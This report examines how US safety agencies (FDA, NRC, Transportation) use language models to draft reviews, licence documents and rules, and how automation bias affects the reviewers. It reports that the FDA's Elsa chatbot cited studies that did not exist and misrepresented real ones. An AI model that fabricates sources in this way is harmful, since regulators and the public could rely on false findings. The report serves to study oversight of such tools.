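# AI-drafted safety recommendations and automation bias in regulatory work

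## What is a safety recommendation, and what changes when AI writes the first draft?

A safety recommendation is a written proposal for an action that would reduce a hazard. In the narrow sense, it is a proposal that accident investigators send to the airline, manufacturer or regulator best placed to act. In a broader sense, the term covers any finding, licence condition or rule text that a safety agency adopts, because officials produce all of these in a similar way, by gathering evidence, deciding what it means for safety and signing the text.

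Agencies have begun to give parts of that work to AI systems, mostly large language models, which are programs that generate text in response to written instructions. The system produces a draft, and a reviewer, the official or engineer who is responsible for the result, checks it, changes it and signs it. The reviewer still formally makes the decision, but the outcome depends a good deal on how they read a text that already looks finished. The main worry is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself.

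### What safety agencies write, and what binds

| Output | Example | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Accident recommendation | Investigators ask an aviation regulator to require a new cockpit display | Advises |
| Licence safety evaluation | Staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission explain why a reactor meets the regulations | Gives reasons; the licence and its conditions bind the operator |
| Drug or device review | Scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration assess a manufacturer's trial data | Advises the officials who decide; where the law demands approval, the manufacturer may not sell without it |
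| Inspection finding | An inspector lists defects at a factory | Varies: some findings only put the company on notice, others become enforceable orders unless the company contests them |
| Rule | A regulator requires certain equipment on all aircraft in busy airspace | Binds everyone it covers |

Even if a text is only advisory, its errors can become binding, because officials use advisory texts to write binding ones. For example, an official writing a licence condition relies on the safety evaluation, so a wrong figure in the evaluation can become a legal limit.

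### One recommendation, from evidence to action

On 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet flying for American Airlines collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people aboard died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, assigned 50 to 60 staff, who gathered 19,000 pages of evidence, according to FedScoop's *FAA, DOD data silos were partly to blame*. A year later, the Board approved 74 findings and 50 recommendations, according to NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). Thirty-three of the recommendations went to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation and runs air traffic control, and eight went to the Army.

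One of the 33 recommendations concerns Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B). ADS-B Out broadcasts an aircraft's position, while ADS-B In receives such data and can show pilots the traffic around them. US rules have required ADS-B Out in busy airspace since 2020 but do not require ADS-B In, which the airliner did not have. The Board's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy (2026), presented the Board's analysis to a Senate committee in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. About 20 seconds before impact, the airline crew heard "Traffic, traffic" from their existing warning system, but it did not indicate where to look. The Board then simulated the flight with an alerting system based on ADS-B. The first simulated alert came 59 seconds before impact and the second at 35 seconds, each with a direction and a distance. The Board concluded that a display fed by ADS-B In could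 have enabled the crew to act earlier. It was right to say only "could", because a simulation of alerts does not establish what two busy pilots would have done with them.

The NTSB (2026) then issued Recommendation A-26-31 in a letter dated 17 February 2026. It asked the FAA to require ADS-B In, with a display and an audible alert, on every aircraft that flies where the rules already require ADS-B Out, and to reply within 90 days.

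NTSB's *Responding to our Safety Recommendations* says the Board "can only make recommendations" and press for action. Recipients may well have to respond. PHMSA's *Aviation Recommendations* states that the law requires PHMSA, the federal pipeline regulator, to do so. But a duty to respond doesn't oblige a recipient to comply. A-26-31 will become binding only if the FAA writes a rule or Congress passes a law.

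The Board grades each response it receives. NTSB's *Status Explanation* defines a response as unacceptable if the recipient disagrees with the need for action, offers an alternative that does not persuade the Board, or moves too slowly. Shepardson (2026) reported on 14 September, in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*, that the Board had graded 11 of the FAA's 33 responses unacceptable. The FAA had not agreed to mandate ADS-B In. Its administrator, Bryan Bedford, had told Reuters in July that the agency could act without Congress but would prefer direction from lawmakers.

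That grade is the Board's opinion of replies to its own advice, so it cannot settle who is right. In November 2024, two months before the collision, the FAA answered an earlier request about passenger-carrying operators by saying that the existing ADS-B requirements were adequate. The Board has recommended ADS-B In since 2008, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz*. The dispute has now reached Congress, where on 17 November 2026 Senator Ted Cruz announced an agreement in principle on a mandate. Terms for military aircraft were still open a day later, according to *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026). *Congress' ADS-B Mandate May Not Happen This Year, Senator Says* (Daleo, 2026) reports that by 20 November Senator Jerry Moran would not have been surprised if the debate ran into 2027.

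Closing a recommendation usually takes several years, according to NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*, but some move much faster. On 11 March 2025 the Board urgently asked the FAA to keep helicopters off a stretch of the river route whenever certain runways were in use. Three days later the FAA removed that stretch from its charts, and the Board closed the recommendation, judging that the FAA had done more than it asked. The FAA can redraw its own chart, whereas a fleet-wide equipment rule imposes costs on thousands of owners and on the armed forces, which probably explains much of the difference.

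The Potomac case is a useful baseline because it involved no AI drafting. A-26-31 is a single sentence of a kind that a language model can write in seconds, but most of the year's work went into establishing what had happened and which changes would have mattered.

### Where AI can enter

AI can enter a process like this one at five points. First, it can search the evidence. No investigator reads 19,000 pages with equal care, and a search tool affects which pages they open first, or at all. Second, it can summarise interviews, maintenance logs or pilot reports, and the reviewer then works from the summaries. Third, it can check a file against requirements. An FAA order requires annual reviews of helicopter route charts, but the agency could not produce any documents showing that anyone had reviewed the Washington chart. A model that compares orders with records might find such a gap. Fourth,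 it can propose a finding, which is a claim about what the evidence means. Fifth, it can write the full draft, with findings, reasoning, recommendation and covering letter.

Of these uses, search may be the hardest for a reviewer to check and full drafting the easiest, even though search looks the most modest and full drafting the boldest. A reviewer can see a false statement in a draft and challenge it. But when the search tool fails to return a report, nothing shows that it is missing, so the reviewer has to suspect that the report exists before looking for it.

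### From forming a view to judging one

An investigator without a draft starts from the record. She decides which facts matter, tries an explanation, looks for evidence that would disprove it, and only then writes. Writing is also a check, because she tends to notice gaps in the argument when she has to write the next sentence. When she is given a full draft, she starts from its explanation and has to decide whether it holds.

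A reviewer would naturally check a draft by asking whether the evidence supports each sentence. This catches false statements but does little to reveal what an accurate draft leaves out. Suppose a model had drafted an account of the Potomac collision from the cockpit recordings alone. It could accurately report that the helicopter's instructor pilot told the controller he had the airliner in sight, that the controller approved his request to keep clear of it by eye, and that the aircraft then collided. Those facts suggest a need for better pilot training. Nothing in the account would lead the reviewer to examine the helicopter route, which left about 75 feet of vertical separation between a helicopter at its maximum recommended altitude over the eastern shore and an airliner descending to the runway. Nor would she be led to the radar data, which showed that helicopters on two river routes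 came within 500 feet of airliners between five and six times a month. To find these problems, she would have to redo part of the original investigation.

A model that has processed every record may also help by listing a hazard that a tired investigator overlooked. Investigators can use the hours saved on writing for checking, but they can also use them for the next case.

### The terms

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes automation bias as over-reliance on an automated system, which in severe cases persists despite contradictory evidence. In one of its examples, which did not involve AI, the UK Post Office trusted a faulty accounting system, and 736 sub-postmasters were wrongfully prosecuted. In regulatory work, a nuclear engineer might show the same bias by accepting a draft's conclusion about a cooling pump without opening the calculation behind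 it.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. One is a commission error, which means acting on wrong advice despite available evidence against it. In the Potomac case, the helicopter was not transmitting ADS-B Out, but the Board found that this did not explain the lack of a better warning, because the airliner had no ADS-B In to use the signal and the controller's radar was tracking the helicopter anyway. Suppose an AI draft plausibly but wrongly blamed the missing signal. An investigator who signed the draft with those facts in the file would make a commission error, and the resulting recommendation would address the wrong fault.

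A person makes an omission error when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Between February 2020 and October 2024, one safety programme received 85 reports from pilots about close calls between helicopters and airplanes near the airport. If an AI summary left out these reports and the investigator looked no further, she would make an omission error.

Complacency means checking a system less because it has usually been right. A drug reviewer who has found forty accurate summaries in a row may read only the conclusion of the next. The Board described a similar problem in the control tower, although the controllers there were relying on pilots rather than a system. Pilots' assurances that they could see other traffic had worked out so often that a controller would find it harder to notice when one did not.

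Anchoring is the influence of a first answer on later judgement, whether that answer came from a person or an AI. For example, an inspector who would have rated a corroded valve "serious" on his own might see "minor" in the draft, change it to "moderate", and believe he has corrected it.

Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of practice. An engineer who has spent years correcting AI-drafted hazard analyses may no longer be able to write one when the system is down. Refresher practice will not solve the problem for a recruit who never learned to write one, because he has no earlier skill to restore.

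An agency wants appropriate reliance from its reviewers, which means that they accept advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. For example, an aviation inspector might keep three sound findings from a draft and strike out the fourth after checking the maintenance log and seeing that it is wrong.

### Four outcomes

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Draft is right** | Sound result, often sooner | Good advice lost, or the work done twice |
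| **Draft is wrong** | The error goes out under the agency's name | The reviewer stops the error |

The main worry about AI drafts is that a reviewer will accept wrong advice, but rejecting good advice is also a failure, and in safety work it can leave a hazard in place. Between June 2022 and May 2025, an FAA system that automatically picks out air traffic events with signs of risk generated 874 reports for the area around the airport. FAA reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers reported several close calls during that time. Homendy criticised the reviews as subjective and largely focused on compliance with regulations. An event can carry some risk without being a near collision, so the reviewers did not make 874 mistakes, but a count of zero suggests that they discarded warnings worth keeping.

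People have reasons to discard warnings. Air traffic controllers also work with an alarm for aircraft on converging paths. In a 2007 analysis of 607 such alarms, which the Board cites, 81 to 87 per cent were nuisance alerts. A controller who ignores an alarm is therefore usually right, but may respond slowly to a real one. Neither system drafts text, but both require a person to judge a machine's output under time pressure.

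Catching more wrong drafts can mean rejecting more right ones. Suppose that 90 of 100 drafts are right and 10 are wrong. A reviewer who signs everything makes 10 errors. A more suspicious reviewer stops eight of the wrong drafts, so her catch rate (the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer corrects) is 80 per cent. But she also rejects 15 right drafts and misses two wrong ones, which makes 17 errors. Her record may still be better for safety if a false finding in force does more harm than a delay, but it may be worse if people are exposed to the hazard while the agency hesitates. The catch rate alone can't show which reviewer's record is better for safety, since a reviewer who rejects every draft scores 100 per cent.

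## Which safety agencies use AI to draft, and for what?

The fullest public accounts of AI drafting in safety work concern the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and Department of Transportation. The FDA has given all its staff access to a chatbot. The NRC has deployed one in-house tool and is piloting a larger number. At the Department of Transportation, senior officials want a language model to write most of each new rule. Officials mainly quote figures on speed and take-up, and much less often on how many drafts were wrong or how often reviewers noticed.

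### The Food and Drug Administration

The FDA launched Elsa, a chatbot for its own employees, in June 2025. At the launch it said staff were already using the tool to speed up reviews of clinical trial protocols, summarise reports of side effects and pick out sites for inspection. A month earlier, when the agency announced the end of a pilot, one of its drug officials said that review tasks that used to take him three days took minutes with AI.

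That is one official's account of his own work, and it is unclear what work those minutes include. Suppose a model summarises a trial report in five minutes and a scientist then spends a day comparing the summary with the report. That takes about two days less than the original three, which is still a large saving. Skipping the comparison would save nearly three days, but nobody would have checked the summary.

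In July 2025, seven weeks after the launch, FDA employees told CNN that Elsa had cited studies that did not exist and had misrepresented real ones. A source, fact or quotation that a model makes up is called a fabrication, though many people call it a hallucination. The employees found Elsa useful for meeting notes and routine messages. The commissioner, Marty Makary, replied that he had not heard those concerns and that staff did not have to use the tool.

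The employees spoke anonymously and gave no count, so their account is evidence that Elsa fabricated studies, but it doesn't show how often. Makary's reply did not dispute the examples. Making the tool optional doesn't help much, because a reviewer who uses Elsa still has to look up every citation, and one who avoids it may still receive a summary that a colleague made with it. An invented study is easier to catch than a misstated result from a real one, because a search for the invented study finds nothing, while only someone who reads the real paper will notice the misstatement.

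The employees also told CNN that Elsa could not open many of the documents that companies submit, so it could not be used for much of the review work. The FDA has since tried to fix this with Elsa 4.0 and a data platform called HALO (Harmonized AI & Lifecycle Operations for Data), both announced in May 2026. According to *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled* (2026), a note by the law firm Hogan Lovells for companies that deal with the agency, HALO merges more than 40 separate sources of applications and submissions. Reviewers used to bring documents to the tool, but officials now say that "Elsa sits on top of our data". Version 4.0 can also generate documents, analyse figures, draw charts, read scanned pages and search the web through a secured channel.

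Elsa drafts text with its document generation function, but its connection to HALO may do more to change how reviewers work. When a scientist uploads one trial report, she knows what material the model had. If she asks Elsa to search a merged store of submissions, she can't easily tell which documents it left out. The search could also find an old safety signal from a related product that she would never have thought to look for. It is unclear how widely Elsa can search, because officials also describe the data as segmented by centre, the FDA's term for its divisions, such as those for drugs and devices.

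The FDA responds to concerns about accuracy by saying that its experts "verify all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation". Taken literally, this would require a scientist to repeat each analysis or trace every result back to the data, which would take up much of the time AI is supposed to save. Skimming the output and checking a few points would save time but provide much less assurance. Hogan Lovells considered it still unclear to what extent Elsa might invent citations or misstate findings. The FDA also says that Elsa does not train on companies' data, which protects trade secrets but has no bearing on whether a summary is accurate.

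No one can work out how reliable version 4.0 is from the 2025 complaints. A change in the underlying language model can alter how often a tool fabricates and what kind of mistakes it makes, so reliability needs to be measured again after each change. Hogan Lovells' list of what is new in version 4.0 covers features and safeguards but does not name the model.

The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told a House committee in April 2026 that more than 90 per cent of FDA reviewers were using AI tools to speed up drug approvals. That figure could include reviewers who run one search a month as well as those who draft whole sections. Another official said that AI had made the handling of freedom-of-information requests roughly 85 per cent more efficient, which could mean that a request that once took 100 minutes now takes 15 (if each request takes 85 per cent less time) or 54 (if staff handle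 85 per cent more requests per hour).

FDA officials told a conference in 2026 that inspectors cannot yet rely on AI in real time during a site visit. They also said that AI makes no regulatory decisions today, though they would not rule this out for the future. AI already helps decide where inspectors spend their time by identifying low-risk facilities for a pilot of one-day assessments. This use produces no draft for anyone to correct. If the model wrongly classes a factory as low-risk, the factory gets a short visit, and inspectors have less time to discover the mistake.

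### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The NRC's published inventory of its AI uses had four entries in January 2026, according to the agency's *How We Are Using AI*. Two were in use. SimplifAI, an in-house tool, finds and generates text for licensing, oversight and other regulatory work, and Microsoft's Copilot is used for routine administration and communication. The other two had not been deployed. One was USAi, a shared government service that gives access to several models, and the other covered tests of ChatGPT and Gemini, partly for drafting and summarising non-sensitive information. The agency states that it does not use AI as a substitute for professional judgement or legal interpretation.

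The NRC's chief data officer, Basia Sall, explained in FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026) that the agency has many different uses for AI but "rolled them up" in its inventory, and that most were still pilots in March 2026. A single entry marked as deployed may therefore cover both a tool people use daily and an experiment in one branch. This grouping also makes comparisons between agencies nearly useless. The Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent, listed almost 450 uses, but it may have counted differently.

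SimplifAI dates from August 2025 and runs on an OpenAI model. An employee types a question into an internal website, and the tool answers from NRC documents instead of the web. Its developers also gave it background on the agency's mission and principles, so users do not have to supply it each time. Working from the agency's own documents should reduce invented sources, though a model can still misread a real document or apply an old precedent to a reactor it doesn't fit.

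*FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, by Scott Flanders, then the agency's chief AI officer, includes "generating first draft documents" among the ways to raise productivity. It also lists licence renewals, environmental reviews, support for rulemaking and inspection preparation as work for generative AI. Because the list mixes current uses with others still in development, it is better evidence of what the agency intends than of what its engineers routinely do.

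The most specific example concerns power uprates, in which an operator asks permission to run a reactor at a higher output. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews*, Tony Nakanishi, a branch chief in reactor licensing, presents two "Companions" within SimplifAI, one for the project managers who run a review and one for the engineers who judge its technical content. Nakanishi says the tool relies on curated documents and predefined prompts so that its outputs are reliable and traceable.

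The agency can test fixed prompts on past applications where it already knows the answer, but fixed prompts also make errors more uniform. When ten engineers each write their own questions, one may think to ask about an unusual valve. If all ten use the same prompt and it leaves out the valve, they will all start from a draft with the same omission.

The NRC is also piloting its in-house AI tool on an application for a new uranium enrichment facility, and staff use Copilot to research precedents and compare documents, according to the NRC's *Licensing Efficiencies*. For 2026, the agency planned to use AI in acceptance reviews, where staff decide whether an application is complete enough to examine, and to pilot AI agents, which carry out a series of steps with less prompting. Applicants may soon draft with AI as well, so a reviewer could be reading one model's summary of another model's text.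 The Energy Department has tried using AI to turn a safety analysis into a licence application, as FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* reported.

Nicholas Buggs, the NRC's chief enterprise architect, told a symposium in March 2026 that subject matter experts are there "the whole time" and that the agency always validates AI output. By September the emphasis had moved to training. Caroline Carusone, who became chief AI officer in June, said employees need to know when AI is appropriate, how to validate and challenge its output, and when human judgement must prevail.

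Carusone also said what would count as success a year later, according to FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*. She wanted to hear that an inspector had spent less time on administration, that a technical reviewer had found relevant information faster, and that a newer employee could draw on decades of institutional knowledge, rather than that the agency had deployed five more tools. Access to that knowledge is pressing because the agency lost about 500 staff on net in two years, according to *Nuclear Power* from GAO, the audit office of Congress.

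She added that none of this should compromise the quality or independence of the agency's decisions. But her three examples are about time and access, and an engineer who finds information faster can still accept a wrong draft. The strategic plan that Flanders issued has a similar weakness. None of its seven groups of performance indicators, which range from productivity to public confidence, is specifically about the accuracy of drafts.

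### Has AI made nuclear reviews faster?

In June 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (Graham, 2026) reported Sall's view that AI is shortening reviews. Reviews have certainly been finishing early. In December 2025, the NRC compared the planned and actual length of six safety reviews. The table below shows the percentage of time saved, calculated from the NRC's figures.

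| Review | Planned | Actual | Time saved | Resources below estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kairos Hermes 1 construction permit | 21 months | 18 months | 14% | 6% |
| Kairos Hermes 2 construction permit | 14 months | 10 months | 29% | 43% |
| Abilene Christian University research reactor | 22 months | 21 months | 5% | 13% |
| Columbia-class submarine propulsion plant | 14 months | 10 months | 29% | 29% |
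| NuScale US460 standard design | 24 months | 22 months | 8% | 8% |
| TerraPower Kemmerer 1 construction permit | 27 months | 18 months | 33% | 11% |

SimplifAI was introduced too late to explain much of the time saved. The NRC granted the Hermes 1 permit in December 2023 and the Hermes 2 permit in November 2024, before the tool existed. TerraPower's review finished nine months early, the largest time saving in the table. But the NRC had completed it by mid-December 2025, so SimplifAI was available for at most the last four and a half months of the 18-month review.

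TerraPower's figures also don't fit well with saved labour as the explanation. The review took a third less time than planned but used only 11 per cent fewer resources. If a drafting tool had done a large share of the engineers' work, the resources should have fallen further. It seems more likely that the NRC gave the project priority or worked on several parts of it at once. Resources fell much further for Hermes 2, by 43 per cent, but the NRC gives a reason unrelated to AI: it reused environmental information from its review of Hermes 1.

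Sall was speaking in June 2026, and these six reviews cannot show what happened in the first half of that year, when more staff had access to the tools. But much else had changed at the agency by then. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which required the NRC to set deadlines of 18 months for new reactors and 12 months for the continued operation of existing ones. Fixed deadlines tend to speed up an agency's work whatever software it uses. The NRC marked the order's first anniversary with a list of approvals, including its fastest review of a second licence extension, and its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the order "was the catalyst", according to POWER's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026). A month later his chief data officer credited AI. Both may be partly right, since AI could have helped staff meet the deadlines.

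The NRC lists many other changes. It has told its advisory committee on reactor safety to concentrate on new and noteworthy issues, and it is cutting its estimated review times by at least 15 per cent. A planned general environmental statement for new reactors would save roughly 6,000 staff hours per application. In fuel facility licensing, 36 process improvements raised the share of work finished on time from 85 to 95 per cent over five years, mostly before SimplifAI was available. Isolating SimplifAI's effect will be no easier in later comparisons, because in October 2026 the agency finalised a rule that lets applicants reuse test data from Energy and Defense Department reactor projects, as FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reported.

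AI has probably saved NRC staff some hours, most plausibly in finding precedents and comparing long documents. The published figures don't support the much stronger claim that it has cut months. Power uprate applications would make a good test because they resemble one another. The agency could use the Companions on some of them and not on others, and record the hours each takes.

To save time, NRC staff now draft safety evaluations early in a review, a change unrelated to AI. But if SimplifAI writes that early draft, the engineer sees a conclusion before she has studied most of the evidence, and it may anchor her judgement.

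### The Department of Transportation

The Department of Transportation oversees the FAA, which would write any rule requiring ADS-B In. In January 2026 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, reported that the department planned to use its own version of Google's Gemini to draft regulations. The report drew on department records and interviews with six employees.

More than 100 employees had attended a demonstration the month before. According to one attendee, the presenter said that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work of writing a rule and that staff could do the rest. He asked the audience for a topic, entered some keywords and got a document resembling a notice of proposed rulemaking, the public filing in which an agency sets out a rule it intends to make. One employee recalled that the document seemed to lack the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations, which is the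 legally binding part of a rule.

Another employee remembered the presenter calling most of what goes into the preamble, the explanatory part of a rule, "word salad". Some preambles are padded, but they also explain why the agency chose one requirement over another. The preamble to a rule on ADS-B In would have to explain which aircraft the rule covers, what the equipment costs their owners, and why the existing requirement to broadcast a position isn't enough. An official who can't defend those answers may not understand the rule well enough to sign it.

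The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, also said the department did not need even a very good rule. "We want good enough," he said, according to meeting notes that ProPublica reviewed. He wanted to go from an idea to a complete draft, ready for the White House office that reviews regulations, in 30 days, and said that getting a draft out of Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes.

The 30-day target is not reckless in itself, because if the first draft takes 20 minutes, staff have almost the whole month to check it. Whether they would do so depends on how many drafts each of them has to handle, and Zerzan's remark that "we're flooding the zone" suggests many. Meanwhile, the department had lost a net of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 attorneys, since Trump returned to office.

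Some parts of this account are better supported than others. Records and several witnesses support the existence of the plan. The presenter's remarks come from the memories of attendees, some of whom disliked what they heard. The claim that the department has already used AI to draft a then-unpublished FAA rule comes from one employee who had been briefed on it. The department did not respond to ProPublica's request for comment. Zerzan called the department "the first agency that is fully enabled to use AI to draft rules", but two senior technology officials elsewhere in the administration were sceptical of his suggestion that it was leading a wider federal effort.

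Staff objected that writing a rule requires knowing the subject, the statutes, existing regulations and case law, and that a mistake could lead to lawsuits, injuries or deaths. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules. He had left in August 2025, before the plan existed, so he was judging only the idea. Another employee thought that in the presenter's vision "our jobs would be to proofread this machine product". This is probably the most serious objection, since proofreading is unlikely to reveal that a draft regulates the wrong piece of equipment.

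The plan's supporters are right that delay matters, because a hazard persists while officials write. Some researchers who follow government AI told ProPublica that a model could save time as a kind of research assistant, with plenty of supervision and transparency. But safety rules are often held up by something other than slow drafting, such as the long dispute over ADS-B In, which a 20-minute draft would not have settled.

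A proposed rule normally goes out for public comment before it becomes final, so airlines or pilots may spot an error that the department's lawyers missed. But agencies have used AI for years to sort those comments, and a model that groups thousands of them by theme could bury a single letter explaining why a requirement won't work. AI-written reasoning might also violate the legal requirement that agencies reason their way to a rule.

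At a separate event in January, Justin Ubert, a cybersecurity official at the department's transit agency, said that many people see humans as a "choke point" that slows AI down. He predicted that people would eventually fall back to overseeing exchanges between AI systems. His prediction was not department policy.

### Other regulators

Much less is known about drafting at other agencies. The NTSB did not use AI to draft its Potomac recommendations, but one investigation can't show whether it does so in other work. The European Medicines Agency has described an AI tool, Scientific Explorer, that helps regulators search past scientific and regulatory documents, which is not drafting. For British regulators of workplace safety, nuclear power, medicines and aviation, and for Europe's aviation regulator, there is no account of a drafting tool as detailed as those from the FDA and the NRC.

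Their staff may still use AI to draft. The NRC keeps its inventory under an executive order and White House guidance, but its four entries omitted most of its pilots. AI drafting is even harder to identify when staff use general office software. An inspector at any agency can paste her notes into Copilot and ask for a letter to the company, and her agency may record this as routine administration or not record it at all.

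## How good are AI-drafted safety analyses and recommendations?

Language models write fluent safety text, and experts who rated it in tests mostly found it relevant to the evidence. The models are much worse at rating how dangerous a hazard is. Little is known about how often they leave out an important hazard, because most tests compare a draft with an expert's text and can't reveal a hazard that the expert also missed.

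### How a drafting system works

A drafting system usually combines a language model with ordinary software. The software finds documents for the model, gives it a structure to fill in, makes it cite sources and checks the result. Each step prevents only some errors.

The software first searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the model's instructions, so the model doesn't have to rely on what it learned in training. *Crash Narrative-Guided Countermeasure Recommendation Using Large Language Models* (Uddin, Abdel-Aty and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of this kind that recommends safety measures for road intersections in Florida. For each intersection, the software looks for others with similar crash reports and gives the model the measures that the researchers had matched to them. This makes fabrication less likely. But if the search misses the only report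 of a crash on a flooded road, the draft will probably not mention drainage.

Safety documents tend to have a fixed form, which software can enforce. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding dangerous commands and interactions as well as broken parts. An AI model first outlines the system, including its controllers, which are the people or devices that give commands. The software then creates four empty slots for each command, one for each way a command can be unsafe under the method. For a car's automatic brake, one slot might cover a command that comes too late. The model must fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply.

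The model therefore can't skip a slot, but the software only creates slots for the controllers in the model's outline. If the outline omits the mechanic who can switch the brake off, the finished table will look complete without a row for him.

The software can also require a source for every claim. This exposes invented studies like Elsa's, but is less effective at catching misread ones. A draft may cite a real page but take a pressure value from the wrong reactor design, or report a test result without the conditions under which it holds.

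Finally, Tetteh and colleagues' tool runs eight automatic checks on the draft, flagging problems such as standards missing from a reference list, claims of completeness, and vague words like "adequate" or "timely". The vagueness check targets recommendations that are too general to act on. "The system should be safe" would fail because nobody could test whether an operator had complied. The tool won't produce a PDF or email the analysis until the errors are gone or an engineer has recorded a reason for overriding them.

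Tetteh and colleagues also tested written rules for the model, such as a ban on inventing sources. They wrote 20 requests designed to provoke faults and graded the answers from 0 to 2. The average rose from 1.03 without rules to 1.85 with them, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. The test was small and designed by the people who built the tool, but the improvement was large. However, the automatic checks mostly concern form. They would pass "The operator shall close the valve within ten seconds" because it is specific and testable, even if the pipe bursts after three seconds.

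The choice of model also affects how much a draft contains. Using the same tool on the same three systems (an automatic brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing controller), GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe commands per system and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. The longer list isn't necessarily better, since it may contain more trivial entries, but a reviewer who receives only the shorter one can't tell what another model would have added.

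### The Everstar trial

The Energy Department's trial of Gordian, a drafting tool made by the New York company Everstar, is an example of these steps in nuclear licensing. The department authorises some demonstration reactors itself, but a commercial reactor needs a licence from the NRC, which requires different documents. In the trial, Gordian took a preliminary safety analysis written for the department, covering a generic high-temperature gas reactor, and converted it into chapter 5 of an NRC licence application.

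According to Nuclear News' *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), experts had written all three main inputs: the preliminary analysis of the reactor, the safety analysis for the Idaho National Laboratory site, and another for microreactor experiments. Gordian could also search the NRC's document database and federal regulations. Experts also wrote "skill modules", sets of instructions that specified what each section had to contain, which regulations it had to address, and how the model should check its output. The modules restricted the model to statements it could cite a source for.

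Gordian produced 208 pages in about a day. The Department of Energy (2026) said that a team typically needs four to six weeks for the same task. The comparison probably overstates the time saved, because it counts only the day spent generating the document. Experts also had to write the modules and review the result, and the department's announcement doesn't say how many hours either took. They could reuse the modules for the next application, but they would have to review each new document.

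An expert checked the output for accuracy, missing information, consistency, grammar and structure. The department's announcement praised its "quality, rigor, and depth". A week later, a spokesperson told Nuclear News that the expert had been more measured, calling the results "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document". Revision 0 is the first issue of an engineering document, and colleagues expect to correct it. That is a good result for a day's work, but it doesn't mean the chapter was ready to submit.

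The spokesperson also said that Gordian needed to improve at distinguishing a parameter's safety limits from its operating ranges, a fault the announcement had left out. Suppose a reactor's coolant normally runs at 650 to 700°C and must never exceed 800°C. If the draft gives 800°C as the top of the operating range, operators could run the reactor right up to the limit, with no margin for a fault. If it gives 700°C as the safety limit, a harmless rise above 700°C would count as a violation. Both numbers would appear in the source documents, so checking that each number has a citation would not catch either mistake.

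Gordian also flagged missing and inconsistent information in its inputs, which could save reviewers considerable work. The spokesperson attributed gaps in the output to the incomplete preliminary analysis, not to the tool. That is reasonable where the information did not exist, but the department did not say how many gaps Gordian found or missed, so it is hard to tell how many of the gaps in the output this explains.

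All these results come from participants in the trial. The department worked with Everstar, Microsoft and two national laboratories. It was still developing a scoring system for Gordian when it announced the success. Everstar (2026) wrote that "expert reviewers" had praised the output, but the department mentioned only one expert. FedScoop listed the NRC as a collaborator, though the department's announcement did not.

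Gordian was drafting for an applicant, who has to argue that a reactor meets the requirements. The regulator has to test that argument, and a tool that is good at organising the evidence for a design may not be good at finding what is wrong with it. The NRC's reviewers can also still catch an error in an application, whereas fewer people are left to catch an error in the NRC's own evaluation.

Conversions like this one will probably become more common now that the NRC lets applicants reuse material from Energy and Defense Department projects. According to FedScoop, the NRC says it will still review each application independently. In November 2026 the reactor developer NuScale Power announced that it was expanding its use of Gordian, including in licensing, after a pilot that "yielded efficiency gains", but it published no error rates.

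### Can models judge a hazard?

Early studies found that models were useful for hazard analysis but unreliable. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) summarises several of them. In one, 64 per cent of a model's answers contained useful information. In another, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe commands that ChatGPT-4 proposed. In a test of four models on a standard method for chemical plants, only 19 to 37 per cent of the scenarios were valid.

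*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine much newer models, including GPT-5.5, on car-industry hazard analyses originally written by certified engineers. In every case, a car produced drive force when it shouldn't, while the speed, weather, road and traffic varied. The model had to describe what could happen and who was at risk, then rate how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how easily people could avoid the harm. A table in the industry's standard, ISO 26262, converts these ratings into a safety level. The lowest level, QM, requires only ordinary quality management, and higher levels require increasingly strict engineering.

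The models identified the people at risk almost perfectly. They did far worse on the chain of events that leads to harm, where the best score for agreement with the engineers was 0.20 out of 1. An AI judge gave these scores, but its ratings closely tracked those of certified engineers on a sample of 180 outputs. Some low scores may reflect a different but valid explanation, but many appear to be real faults, because the researchers found that models often left out circumstances critical to the scenario.

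GPT-5.5 chose the correct safety level in 41.5 per cent of cases. It scored only 0.261 out of 1 on a measure that gives rare and common levels equal weight, though this was the best result of any model. Two engineers who checked the reference answers agreed with each other about 90 per cent of the time, but they would probably have agreed less often if each had written the analyses from scratch instead of reviewing existing ones.

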